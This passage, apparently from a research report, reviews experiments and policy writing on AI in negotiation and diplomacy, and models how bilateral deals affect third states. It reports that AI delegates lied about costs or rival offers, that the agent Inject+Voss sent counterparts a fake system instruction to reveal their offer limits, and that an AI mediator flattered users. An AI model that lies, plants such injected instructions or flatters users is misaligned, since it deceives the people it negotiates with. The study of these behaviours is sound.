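When AI delegates negotiated with each other in *PieArena*, the one that lied more tended to get the larger share. Lie rates ranged from about 11% for Grok 4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, and were often higher when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a lie rate of 23% in talks with several issues and 50% in talks about a price. The researchers suggest that a delegate haggling over a single number has little to argue with except claims that nobody can check, such as its costs or a rival offer. Myerson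 and Satterthwaite proved that in this kind of bargaining, private information must make the parties miss some deals.

### Warmth and failed talks

A delegate can raise the joint gain just by keeping the other side in the talks, because failed talks produce no joint gain. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, saw this in a competition organized from MIT, where 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations with one another. In the main round, they bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The researchers used GPT-4.5 to rate how warm and dominant each set of instructions was.

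Across all negotiations, warm agents earned more for themselves and produced a larger joint gain, because they reached agreement more often. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned less than cold agents, and warmth had no significant effect on the joint gain. Dominant agents claimed more value when they got a deal, but their talks took longer, and longer talks more often ended without a deal.

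Suppose a cold agent gets 60 of 100 points in each deal but closes only six deals in ten, while a warm agent gets 50 and closes nine. The cold agent averages 36 points per negotiation and the warm one 45. The other side gains even more from the change, going from an average of 24 points to 45. In this example, one party raises the joint gain by half by choosing a warmer agent, and the other party doesn't have to adopt anything.

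The participants chose how warm their agents would be, so the warm agents may also have had better instructions in other ways. *Project Deal* found less of an effect from tone. Employees who told Claude to bargain aggressively were no more or less likely to sell their items, and did not get significantly better prices once the researchers accounted for their higher asking prices. But that experiment was much smaller, and its participants were colleagues.

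One successful agent, Inject+Voss, relied on trickery. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) explains that Inject+Voss sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening bid to their final one, with a promise that it would not see the answers. It was among the best agents at claiming value, but Vaccaro and colleagues report that it ranked in the bottom 12% for how satisfied its counterparts were. A person would probably find such a request absurd, but an AI delegate that falls for it reveals its principal's limit. Sending an AI delegate to negotiate alone can therefore leave a party worse off than having no AI.

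The agent that earned the most in negotiations with several issues relied on preparation, as Rana's negotiators did. Before making offers, it worked through its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities, and it kept this reasoning hidden. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, and its counterparts were among the most satisfied in the competition.

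### AI as a mediator

Hale and Gratch tested their AI mediator on 164 people who played the seller in the jersey dispute, each facing GPT-4o as the buyer. The AI mediator joined 55 of the disputes, a human mediator joined 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. The human mediators were crowd workers with no mediation training. In the AI-mediated disputes, a small model read each message and rated the need to intervene on a scale of one to ten. If the rating was above seven, GPT-5 wrote to the parties.

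The AI mediator seemed to calm the sellers. Their average negative emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 just before its messages to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly after human mediators' messages, or in disputes without a mediator at the moments when the AI would have stepped in. The scores combine anger, fear and sadness as rated by another language model, GPT-4.1. Its ratings agreed moderately with those of human raters for anger but hardly at all for sadness or fear, so the finding is credible mainly for anger.

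The AI mediator also suggested a trade at 38% of the points where it could have spoken, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one dispute, it offered two packages. The buyer could post a short apology in return for store credit and the removal of the seller's review, or return the jersey for a full refund, after which both sides would post neutral updates. A human mediator in another dispute wrote only that both sides would have to make some compromises.

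The evidence that these suggestions led to better deals is weaker. If the AI is good at finding trades, its advantage over human mediators should grow as the two sides' priorities diverge. The joint gain did follow this pattern, but it was only marginally significant, since chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 6% of the time (p = 0.056). The pattern was significant for the sellers' points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyers' (p = 0.16).

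This analysis also left out the disputes without a mediator. It suggests that an AI mediator may do better than an untrained human one when there is much to trade, but not that it does better than no mediator, which is the comparison that matters for two states that would otherwise negotiate alone.

Hale and Gratch did make that comparison for failed talks. The parties walked away in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. The differences were not statistically significant. With so few disputes, the figures are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 25 percentage points in the failure rate to an increase of about 11 when an AI mediator is used instead of none.

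The sellers' bonus depended on getting what they had said they wanted, so they had good reason to state their priorities honestly. The experiment therefore shows what a mediator can do with reliable information, but not how well one would do when the parties have reasons to mislead it. It also didn't test a dispute between two people, because every buyer was an AI.

### Preparing one party at a time

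One side can prepare privately with an AI mediator even if the other side doesn't take part. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* compared such a system with professional human mediators. In the first study, 38 students spent eight to ten minutes preparing for an argument with roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Both kinds of mediator increased the students' trust and their confidence in a good outcome for everyone. The AI inferred the students' preferences with 36% less error than the human mediators, which should make trades easier to find.

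The AI also agreed with the students too much. About 37% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking with the AI (up 0.20 points on a five-point scale) but less important after talking with a human mediator (down 0.36 points). A party that comes to care more about everything has fewer concessions to offer, so a flattering adviser could shrink the joint gain even while its user feels better prepared.

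The researchers then told the AI to challenge vague answers and make students consider how others might see the dispute. In a second study with 22 students, the share of affirming messages fell to 17%. The students' confidence in negotiating rose significantly, but their trust in the mediator did not. None of the students in either study negotiated afterwards, so the studies don't show whether the preparation would have created value or helped them claim it.

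### Pairs that differ in power

A better model can give a state an advantage, but its power in a negotiation also depends on how well it can do without a deal. Most of these experiments did not vary that separately from the AI. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, buyers and sellers both got nothing if they walked away. Rana's comparison of one-sided and two-sided use concerns unequal access to AI, which can exist between equally powerful parties.

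*PieArena* measures how the two sides split the gain from a deal beyond what they could get by walking away. This is a good way to compare skill, but it leaves out much of what makes a state powerful. Suppose a large state can get 70 without a deal and a small one can get 10, while a deal is worth 100 in total, which leaves 20 to bargain over. If the small state's delegate wins 60% of that 20, the small state gets 22 in total and the large one gets 78.

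Zhu, Sun and colleagues came closer to varying power when they gave the buyers' delegates different budgets. The delegates with the smallest budgets bargained hardest, and their discounts were on average nearly nine percentage points larger than those won by the delegates with the largest budgets. Delegates with ample budgets tended to accept the first price within their budget. A rich party that gives such a delegate a generous limit may therefore lose some of its advantage even without pressure from the other side.

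Extreme inequality may also make warmth matter less in bargaining, according to Jared Curhan, one of the researchers behind the MIT competition, whom Walsh quotes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. A party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves.

*LLM Rationalis?* tested the effects of unequal power by comparing how people and four language models negotiated in six scenarios. The people adapted their offers to the situation, while the models kept anchoring at the extremes of the possible range, whatever their leverage. A weak state could do worse with such a model negotiating for it than without one, because if the model makes demands that only a strong state could sustain, the other side can walk away and lose little.

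## How are states using AI in negotiation, and do the experimental gains carry over?

On 27 November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy for economic cooperation with foreign countries, said AI can help a government prepare for talks, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's report *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026). He said users can load data into a model, ask what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments. He added that people must always check the answers.

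Putin's negotiator Dmitriev said at an AI conference in Moscow, run by the bank Sberbank, that he consults AI. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026), took him to mean that he consults it about a peace deal with Ukraine, but he doesn't name any agreement in the words it quotes. Which model he meant is also unclear. He praised Russian ones, though АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) points out that he had recently described discussing Russia with Grok, an American model.

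This is one-sided use, aimed at claiming value. It would create value only if the model happened to find changes that did little harm to the counterpart's interests. Dmitriev didn't mention asking what the counterpart wants. The most successful agent in the MIT competition worked that out before making any offer.

### Private preparation and shared tools

Governments are publicly known to use AI mostly for coaching and team support, which are among the roles described in MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* (2026). A state can adopt these without asking anyone. Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) lists drafting speeches, analyzing video of UN Security Council debates, sorting consular emails and spotting early signs of conflict, and adds that AI can simulate negotiations. It urges the US State Department to build a secure system that includes negotiation modeling, so the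 department presumably did not yet have a complete one. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also wants the US government to acquire more negotiating expertise and modern tools for testing strategies.

No documented case has turned up of two governments accepting the same AI mediator, though one may exist, since governments keep much of their mediation secret. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes the nearest known case, in which climate negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn in July 2025 and used AI together to set priorities and find common ground. They were aligning their positions rather than bargaining as opponents, so they had less reason to hide their limits from the tool. Nine states form 36 pairs, but the main value of a common position is probably what it helps the nine get from other states,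 which the pair-by-pair formula leaves out.

States could also benefit from AI through a human mediator who uses it. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) draw on a workshop that CSIS and the Doha Forum held with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. They conclude that AI should support work the mediator controls, such as pulling together scattered information, translating, exploring scenarios and monitoring an agreement after signature. The parties would then have to accept only the mediator, as they do now. If the mediator found better packages, both governments could gain without adopting AI themselves.

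But concerns about trust and confidentiality also came up at the workshop. A party that learned its private remarks had been entered into a commercial chatbot might well leave the talks. Atalan and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow pilot of a tool that simulates scenarios, which suggests that this work is still at an early stage.

There is little evidence on whether any of this improves negotiations, partly because governments seldom check. At a panel in India in February 2026, Robyn Scott, who runs the government training company Apolitical, presented a survey of 5,000 public servants. More than 90% saw great potential for AI in the public sector, but many pilot projects had no systematic evaluation, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026).

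Practitioners are beginning to share their experience with AI. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI Negotiation Forum* page describes an online meeting in January 2026 that aimed to review current innovation and its risks. The organizers published a final report, then opened a 30-question survey on how AI is changing negotiators' daily work. The forum will discuss the answers in January 2027. Rana, who ran the ChatGPT experiment, sits on the forum's steering committee.

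### Drafting a peace for Ukraine

CSIS has also tested whether a language model can draft a peace agreement. For *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, researchers gave a model the full text of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine. The model looked up relevant passages before it answered, which reduces invented facts. The researchers first asked what past agreements had in common, then what would matter in Ukraine and what could block a deal. Finally, they asked for three draft agreements.

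The most modest draft has a ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal but no security guarantees for Ukraine. The middle draft adds a buffer zone, international monitors and a nonaggression pact. Under it, Ukraine becomes neutral and recovers only part of its land. In the most ambitious draft, Russia leaves all disputed territory and recognizes Ukraine's borders, and the two countries sign a mutual defense pact.

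Neither government seems likely to sign that pact. The drafts contain the usual parts of a peace agreement, but the model had no measure of which concessions Moscow or Kyiv would trade for which, so it could not search for a joint gain as a mediator does in the laboratory. The CSIS researchers caution that models need proper benchmarks and current, tailored data to produce reliable insights.

The researchers asked the model for an alternative because some readers might find even the ambitious draft unfavorable to Ukraine. Their request was much like Dmitriev's follow-up question, but with Ukraine in mind. If both governments ask for such revisions, each may arrive with a better-argued draft that is further from the other's.

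IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* reports that a related simulator adds data from experts who played out the negotiation, along with specialists' views on which trade-offs are possible. This is closer to what a mediator needs, but an expert's guess about what Russia would trade is a weak substitute for knowing what it would trade.

### How good is the advice?

In *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025), the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on peace negotiations, tested six language models as advisers on three scenarios from Syria, Sudan and Mexico. The dataset describes the models as free-access. Two separate teams of five researchers scored each response from 0 to 10 on ten criteria, such as whether the model looked into the situation before giving advice and whether it disclosed risks. The pass mark was 50 out of 100, and no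 model came close.

Two weeks later, IFIT published a second test in which the only change was a paragraph of instructions on good practice before two of the three scenarios. *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 17.3 points. A year later, IFIT repeated the original test with the same six brands and scenarios, and reported the results in *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026).

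| Model | July 2025 | August 2025, with added instructions | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 59.7 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | Below 50 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | Below 50 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 50.3 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | Below 50 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | Below 50 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | About 44 | 37.1 |

One paragraph of instructions seems to have helped more than a year of progress in the models did. The comparison is rough, because the second test dropped a scenario and its instructions came from the scoring criteria. It still suggests that a foreign ministry could get much better advice than the default by telling the model how to behave. For checking what the user wanted to achieve, the models scored 0.06 out of 10 in the first test and 2.82 with the instructions. A model can't find good trades without knowing the user's goals, so a diplomat can solve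 much of the problem by stating them at the start.

The scores measure how well the answers match IFIT's idea of professional practice. Nobody acted on the advice, so the tests don't show whether a model that scores 60 leads to better agreements than one that scores 30. The scenarios also came from IFIT's work inside three countries in conflict, and they may have little in common with a quota swap between two governments on good terms.

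### Small delegations

AI should help most where people are short of time, and small states have the fewest diplomats. *Diplomacy in the AI Era* (Foloppe, 2025), a master's thesis, draws on interviews with diplomats to study missions to the UN in Geneva that have five or fewer diplomats. Their staff often cover several subjects each, can't read all the documents and sometimes have to work without a translation. Foloppe finds that AI can make these delegations more effective if they have suitable tools, data protection and training. But large delegations have more resources to use the same technology, so the gap between large and small delegations may grow.

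A small state can gain from AI in negotiation even if it falls further behind a larger neighbor. Suppose a deal between them is worth 100, and the small state gets 40. If both sides adopt AI and the total rises to 130, but the small state's share falls to 35%, it gets 45.5. The large state goes from 60 to 84.5, and the gap between them nearly doubles, from 20 to 39. The large state may then use its extra wealth against the small one in their next deal.

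Participants in the Belfer Center's MOVE 37 project, which develops AI tools for diplomacy, emphasized different aims at the February panel. Michael McQuade, who runs the program behind the project, said AI could give negotiators competitive leverage and worsen inequalities in information if the tools don't spread widely. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, argued that the tools shouldn't be designed to beat the person across the table. The Belfer Center now presents the project as *Computational Statecraft*. The project is also developing guidelines for negotiators, and it scheduled a briefing with a demonstration for April 2026 (Belfer Center, 2026).

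### What the laboratory leaves out

Secrecy mostly delays the gains from private preparation. A ministry can't safely type its real limits into a public chatbot, but it can wait for a secure system and then prepare much as Rana's negotiators did. But waiting can do harm in a war. Mark Freeman, IFIT's director, told WBGO (2025), an American public radio station, that there is often only a short time when negotiation can help before a conflict becomes entrenched.

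Secrecy reduces the gain from a shared mediator. Hale and Gratch's mediator had access to both sides' preferences, but a government that hides half of its priorities will miss trades that depend on the hidden ones, however long it waits.

Domestic ratification can make a deal less likely, but it doesn't lower the value of a deal that passes. Where approval is certain but slow, it only delays the gain. In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, that agree on their chances in a war might both accept any deal that gives A between 0.60 and 0.80 of what is in dispute. If A's parliament rejects anything below 0.68 and B's parliament rejects anything above 0.74, the range shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06, so a deal is harder to find. But a deal at 0.70 still saves both sides the full cost of war. An AI adviser could help by checking drafts against what legislators have said in public. If the two parliaments'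 limits don't overlap, better advice won't produce a deal that both will ratify.

Negotiations with many officials on each side create work that AI is good at. Ramos recalled that negotiations over UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics involved 193 countries and 55,000 comments, and said AI could have helped map the countries' positions. Participants in most experiments have far less to read, so the experiments may understate how much AI helps with this kind of work.

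But a government also finds it harder than a single person to trade across issues. The buyer in the jersey dispute can give up the review to win the refund, because both scores belong to the buyer. In a government, the fisheries ministry may lose the fish while the trade ministry gets the tariff cut. Unless someone above them can overrule or compensate the fisheries ministry, it may block a trade that would benefit the country. A ministry with a veto can therefore reduce the gain from negotiating, not just delay it as extra signatures do.

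States' stakes are also hard to score. Charlie Posniak, a MOVE 37 researcher, named defining success as one of three main technical problems for AI in diplomacy, along with deliberate misrepresentation and changing strategic interactions. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), which reports on consultations with mediators and technologists, says that parties to armed conflicts rarely make simple cost-benefit calculations. An AI that misjudges what a shrine or an apology is worth may recommend the wrong package, and time alone won't correct the error. This difficulty reduces the gain from searching for trades but not from faster reading and translation. It also makes success hard to detect, because a government that signs a treaty gets no score to compare with what it would have had otherwise.

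Weak enforcement also reduces the gain. Participants in an experiment usually get their points as soon as they agree, whereas a state may break its promise years later. For example, a deal might gain the two sides 100 in total if both keep it and lose them 50 if one breaks it. If the deal has a 60% chance of holding, the expected gain is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. AI monitoring might raise the chance that the deal holds.

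For Ukraine, the CSIS researchers conclude that a lasting peace also needs other countries to monitor the agreement, guarantee security and enforce the terms. Russia and Ukraine's gains from a deal would then depend on those countries too, contrary to the pair-by-pair formula. Norway and the UK depend less on outside enforcement for their quota swaps because they negotiate every year, and a government that cheats risks losing the next swap. Their quotas are also measured in tonnes, and their officials have negotiated many swaps before. The laboratory gains are more likely to carry over to a negotiation like theirs than to one meant to end a war.

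## When does a deal between two states help or harm the others?

Even if AI raises the joint gain from a deal as much as the best experiments suggest, that gain includes only what the two signers get. When the buyer in the jersey dispute takes down the bad review, future customers lose a warning, but the score doesn't count their loss. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School calls this "parasitic value creation", according to *Dealmaking*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. Negotiators look so hard for benefits to the people at the table that they overlook harm to everyone else.

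The drug company Merck, for example, sold two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, and kept making them under contract. Ovation then raised the prices at least tenfold. Both companies apparently profited, and Merck avoided the bad publicity of raising the prices itself. An AI mediator that served only the two companies could have recommended the same deal.

### Adding the outsiders to the formula

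To give the benefit to the whole world, the pair-by-pair formula needs a second term for each deal, the effect on third parties:

W = Σ [v(i, j) + e(i, j)], summed over all pairs i, j that make a deal

Here v(i, j) is the joint gain of the two signers, and e(i, j) is the total benefit or harm to all other states, whether or not they use AI.

If e is zero, the deal is neutral and the original formula gives the right answer. An agreement on who dredges a border river and who may fish from which bank is usually close to neutral, but not if it also lets the two states take water that a third state needs downstream.

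If e is positive, the original formula understates the benefit. For example, two states that end a war also help the neighbors that took in refugees or lost a trade route. If e is negative, as with a pact aimed at a neighbor, the formula overstates the benefit and may even count a net harm as a benefit. In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Poland between them, which the formula would count as a success because it includes only the two states' joint gain.

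A deal's small effects on outsiders matter when there are many of them. In a group of 20 states, every bilateral deal leaves 18 outsiders. If the two signers gain 10 between them and each outsider loses 0.6, the 20 states together lose 0.8. If each outsider gains 0.6 instead, the total gain is 20.8, more than twice what the signers get.

### Three good deals that add up to a loss

Suppose there are three states, and each pair can make a deal that gives its signers 5 each and costs the outsider 12.

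| Deals signed | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–B | 5 | 5 | −12 | −2 |
| A–B and B–C | −7 | 10 | −7 | −4 |
| All three | −2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |

Every pair wants to sign, because a deal adds 5 to each signer's result whatever the third state does. A state that refuses every deal does worst. A loses 12 if it stays out while B and C sign, but only 2 if it also signs with both of them. So all three deals go ahead, and every state ends up worse off than if none had signed.

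Making bargaining easier can cause this loss. If each deal used to take 11 points' worth of diplomats' time and effort, no pair would have bothered. If AI removes almost all of that effort, all three pairs sign and the total falls from 0 to −6. Researchers studying the technology could easily miss the damage, because all three governments have adopted it, every negotiation has succeeded, and each pair has a joint gain of 10.

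The benefit in this example is still additive over pairs, since each deal contributes −2 to the total regardless of the others. But a single state's outcome depends heavily on deals it has no part in.

The three states could avoid the loss by agreeing to sign nothing. Or C could pay A and B 11 to drop their deal, which would leave all three better off than if A and B signed. But a pair that can collect 11 for dropping a harmful plan has a reason to come up with other harmful plans.

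### Too many harmful deals, too few helpful ones

Economists call effects on third parties externalities. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) shows how they distort a set of bilateral contracts. In its model, a principal publicly offers a separate contract to each of several other parties, who then accept or refuse. If the contracts don't affect those who refuse, the principal's most profitable offers are also the best for the whole group. The principal tends to make too many contracts if they harm those who refuse, and too few if they help them.

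People will pay more for a contract, or accept less for signing it, when refusing would leave them badly off. For example, a large state might offer basing treaties to two small neighbors. Each base is worth 1 to the large state and costs its host 3. A small state without a base loses 12 if the other has one, because the large state's forces then back the other's claims against it. If each expects the other to sign, the large state can charge each of them 9 for the treaty, since signing then costs 3 + 9 = 12, the same as refusing. The large state gains 20 and the small states lose 24 between them, so the three states together lose 4.

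The small states would lose nothing if both refused. But if their agreement to refuse is only informal, the large state can break it by paying one of them slightly more than 3 to sign. The other then faces a loss of 12 and will pay almost 9 for its own treaty, so the large state still comes out about 8 ahead. A binding agreement to refuse would prevent this, so faster bargaining could also help the small states if they make that agreement before the large state reaches either of them.

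Segal's result on too many or too few contracts depends on the assumptions that the total benefit varies only with the overall amount of trade and that everyone trades in steps of the same size. He gives a numerical example in which these conditions fail and there is too much trade even though it helps outsiders. The conditions also exclude the case of a single nuclear weapon for sale to one of several rival nations, because the harm depends on who gets it. The three-state example has no principal, so his theory applies to it only by analogy, though in both cases the signers ignore a harm that falls on somebody else.

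Secrecy creates another problem, even when contracts do no harm to those who refuse them. In one of Segal's examples, a supplier sells to two competing firms, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity. The three do best together if the firms buy 1/2 in total, say 1/4 each. But once one firm has bought its 1/4, the supplier and the other firm do best by trading 3/8, which lowers the price and cuts the first firm's revenue by a quarter. A state that signs a security pact with a larger one runs a similar risk if the larger state can then negotiate privately with the smaller one's rival. Confidential AI mediators might make such talks easier to arrange.

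If the principal can make each contract depend on how the others respond, it can maximize the group's total benefit by threatening anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available, but it keeps most of that benefit itself.

States may make too few deals that help others. If a ceasefire would gain two states 10 and their neighbors 30, but costs the two states 12 to negotiate, they won't make it unless the neighbors contribute. AI can help by lowering that cost below 10. But lower bargaining costs don't always eliminate the loss from missed or delayed deals. Gomes, in *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, models contracts that the parties can renegotiate over time. When a contract among all of them would be wasteful and deals benefit outsiders, he finds that deals are delayed and some of the loss may remain even as the obstacles to bargaining disappear.

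### Trade that moves from one partner to another

In *The Customs Union Issue*, the economist Jacob Viner (1950) developed the concepts of trade creation and trade diversion. A deal creates trade if a country starts to import something it used to make itself at a higher cost. It diverts trade, which harms outsiders, if the country only switches from a cheaper outside supplier to a partner that no longer pays the tariff.

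Suppose country A charges a $3 duty on every imported shirt. Country C sells shirts for $10 and country B sells them for $11, so with the duty they cost $13 and $14, and A buys from C. If A drops the duty for B alone, B's shirts cost $11, so A switches to B and C loses its sales. A's shoppers save $2 a shirt, but its treasury loses $3, so A as a whole loses $1 on every shirt it would have bought anyway. If B earns less than $1 a shirt from the extra sales, A and B together lose money on those shirts.

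If A had instead been making its own shirts for $12, the same deal would have saved it $1 a shirt. C would have lost nothing, because it wasn't selling shirts to A.

An AI adviser that searches thousands of tariff lines for useful concessions will probably find some that create trade and some that divert it from C. Nothing steers it toward trade creation unless somebody tells it to count C's losses, and A's trade ministry may not count the lost duties either if they belong to the treasury's budget. Bazerman advises human negotiators to ask whether an agreement brings a net increase in value to society. A mediator could estimate this for each package it proposes, but the two governments choosing the mediator may prefer one that doesn't.

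### Twelve points that any two can split

In the cases so far, a deal between A and B has not stopped either of them from also making a deal with C. When states compete for the same prize, a deal with one rules out a deal with the other. Suppose three players have 12 points to share, and any two of them can decide the split. If A and B take 6 each, C gets nothing, so C offers B 7 and keeps 5. That leaves A with nothing, and A can offer C 6 and keep 6. B is now left out and can outbid A.

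An equal split is no safer, because any two players can drop the third and go from 4 points each to 6. No other division is safe either. A pair has no reason to break away only if its members already hold 12 points between them. For all three pairs, that adds up to 36 points, but this counts each player twice, so the players would need 18 points in total and they have only 12. If cooperation among all three produced 18, a split of 6 each would hold.

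The pair-by-pair formula fails here because adding up the 12 that each pair can get gives a total of 36, but the three states together can never have more than 12. AI can't raise that limit by making offers faster, and it might only help the states outbid each other sooner. A deal lasts in this situation because breaking it takes time, costs something or damages a reputation.

### AI delegates that others didn't know about

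Two three-player experiments have tested how AI affects the people around it, and their results seem to disagree. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu and colleagues had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each player knew what the chips were worth to them but not to the others. On their turn, players proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green. The other two privately accepted or declined, and if both accepted, one was chosen at random to make the trade. Each trade also affected the third player, because it changed which chips the other two could offer next.

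Each group played one game with an AI adviser that recommended moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with a delegate that acted alone. All three AIs ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could ignore the AI on any turn and could not see whether the others were using it.

The comparison groups, which had no AI, came from an earlier study, *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), and had achieved 54% of the possible joint gain. Access to a delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, while the adviser and the coach made almost no difference. People changed 29% of the adviser's proposed trades before submitting them, more often making them smaller than larger, and revised only about 30% of their own offers after hearing from the coach. Even so, 44% said they would choose the adviser for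 another game, and only 19% the delegate.

People who had access to an AI delegate but never used it to make a proposal gained 21.6% more than players in the groups without AI, and slightly more than the people who did use the delegate. The researchers suggest that delegates proposed better trades, which helped everyone. If so, a state could benefit from its neighbors' AI without adopting any.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The p-value for the 21.6% was 0.054, and it rose to 0.16 after correcting for multiple tests. Players also chose whether to use the delegate, so those who didn't may have been better bargainers. One reason to suspect this is that the games with an adviser had about as many accepted AI-assisted trades, of similar value, but people who never used the adviser did no better than players without AI. Because the comparison groups took part in an earlier study,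 some of the difference may also come from changes in who signed up.

### People labeled as AI

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied the 12-point game with 2,234 people. Players moved around a grid in which each cell stood for one way to divide the points. If at least two players stayed on the same cell for ten seconds, the deal was final. The points lost value steadily and were worth nothing after two minutes. Each group played ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round set each player's bonus.

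Every player was human, but the screen labeled some of them as AI. Players saw their opponents' labels but not their own. In groups with both labels, players labeled as AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 the others earned, even though only the label differed.

Most of this gap came from worse terms rather than exclusion. Players labeled as AI were part of 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for the others, which accounts for 29% of the gap. The other 71% came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The bias was present from the opening offers. When players without the AI label faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. Players who were labeled as AI without knowing it did much the same.

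The gap didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds. It was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person (£0.148 a round) as when the AI was independent (£0.160), though the data can't quite rule out a small difference. If the same penalty applied to states, a delegate would have to earn about 21% more than its principal could earn alone to break even.

In the three-player game, any two players could have kept all 12 points for themselves, but 57.8% of the agreements included all three. Even in those agreements, players labeled as AI earned less. A small state that joins a regional deal may likewise get poor terms.

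### Why the two results differ

| | Chip trading | Splitting 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| Can a deal raise the total? | Yes | No, except by saving time |
| What does a player left out of a deal get? | Keeps its own chips | Nothing |
| Who makes the decisions? | People, with real AI if they want it | People only |
| Do the others think they face AI? | No | Yes, if the label says so |

Zhu and colleagues measured what real AI proposals do when nobody knows where they come from, in a game where better proposals can make everyone richer. Godazgar and colleagues studied how people treat someone they believe to be AI, using a game where each point one player gains is lost by another. Both results can be true, since an AI delegate might improve the trades on offer while its user gets a smaller share of the benefit because the others know about it. Zhu and colleagues warn that the benefit to non-users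 might disappear entirely if players knew AI was involved, because they might become suspicious and bargain more defensively.

Diplomacy resembles one game or the other depending on the subject. Talks about fish quotas, visas and research funding are mostly like chip trading, because a state that sits out a swap keeps what it had. Talks about who gets a single naval base or joins a ruling coalition in an international body are closer to the 12-point game. States can also keep an AI adviser secret, but both sides have to know about a shared mediator, so neither is the only one labelled as using AI. Neither experiment tested how outsiders treat a pair that has used a shared mediator.

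### Tools for small groups

Better coordination can help a few people act against everyone else. Forethought warns that the tools it describes could help people fix prices, run crime rings and even plot coups, and that AI companies might use them to collude against the rest of society. It worries most about the confidential versions. In its design for matching people with shared interests, complete privacy would help criminals find one another, while too little would help companies and governments spy on people. Forethought isn't sure how to solve this but suggests a filter that controls who can see which data.

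Forethought replies that developers can choose which versions of these tools to build and favor those that help defenders. The same tools could let large groups organize to avoid exploitation by a small clique. Forethought expects that speeding up some versions will do more good than harm, but admits that it doesn't yet know which ones are best. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Forethought, 2026), the series that includes these designs, lists finding coalitions among the uses of coordination tools, and both the clique and its opponents need to do that.

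A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose three of 20 states plan something that would cost the other 17 a total of 30, and organizing a group costs 1 for every pair of states in it. The three can organize at a cost of 3, but the 17 don't resist because organizing would cost them 136, more than the plan would. If AI cuts the cost of organizing by 90%, it falls to 0.3 for the three and 13.6 for the 17, so resisting becomes worthwhile. The three could organize either way, so in this case the lower cost changes only what the 17 can do.

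The calculation assumes that the 17 states know about the plan and have the same tools, and that cost didn't keep the three from organizing. If distrust had stopped them, a confidential mediator could solve that problem and keep the others from finding out until it was too late to react. Outsiders are therefore more likely to benefit from cheap tools for open negotiation that every government can use than from tools that let a few states strike secret deals.

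## Which coordination problems cannot be split into pairs?

In most of the deals described so far, the two signers got what they had bargained for, even if outsiders gained or lost. For some problems, a deal between two states can't ensure that. If two states wipe out a disease inside their own borders, travelers from a third can bring it back, and no AI mediator can write a bilateral deal that prevents this.

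A problem is separable if states can split it into bilateral deals that keep their value when others stay out. Three questions help to sort the cases:

1. Does a deal between two states keep its value if everyone else stays out?
2. Can outsiders undo it?
3. Does either signer's willingness depend on what a third state does?

The pair-by-pair formula fits best when the answers are yes, no and no. For most real problems, the answers are a matter of degree. The questions also leave out harm to third parties, so a separable deal can still be bad for the world.

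| Problem | Value if everyone else stays out | Can outsiders undo it? | Does willingness depend on a third state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline or incidents-at-sea accord | Nearly all | Hardly | Rarely |
| Cutting emissions | Some | Partly, by emitting more | Often |
| Eradicating smallpox | Fewer cases, but no eradication | Yes, by reinfecting the signers | Sometimes |
| Bringing the nuclear test ban into force | None | Yes, because 44 states each have a veto | Yes |

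### Deals that need only two states

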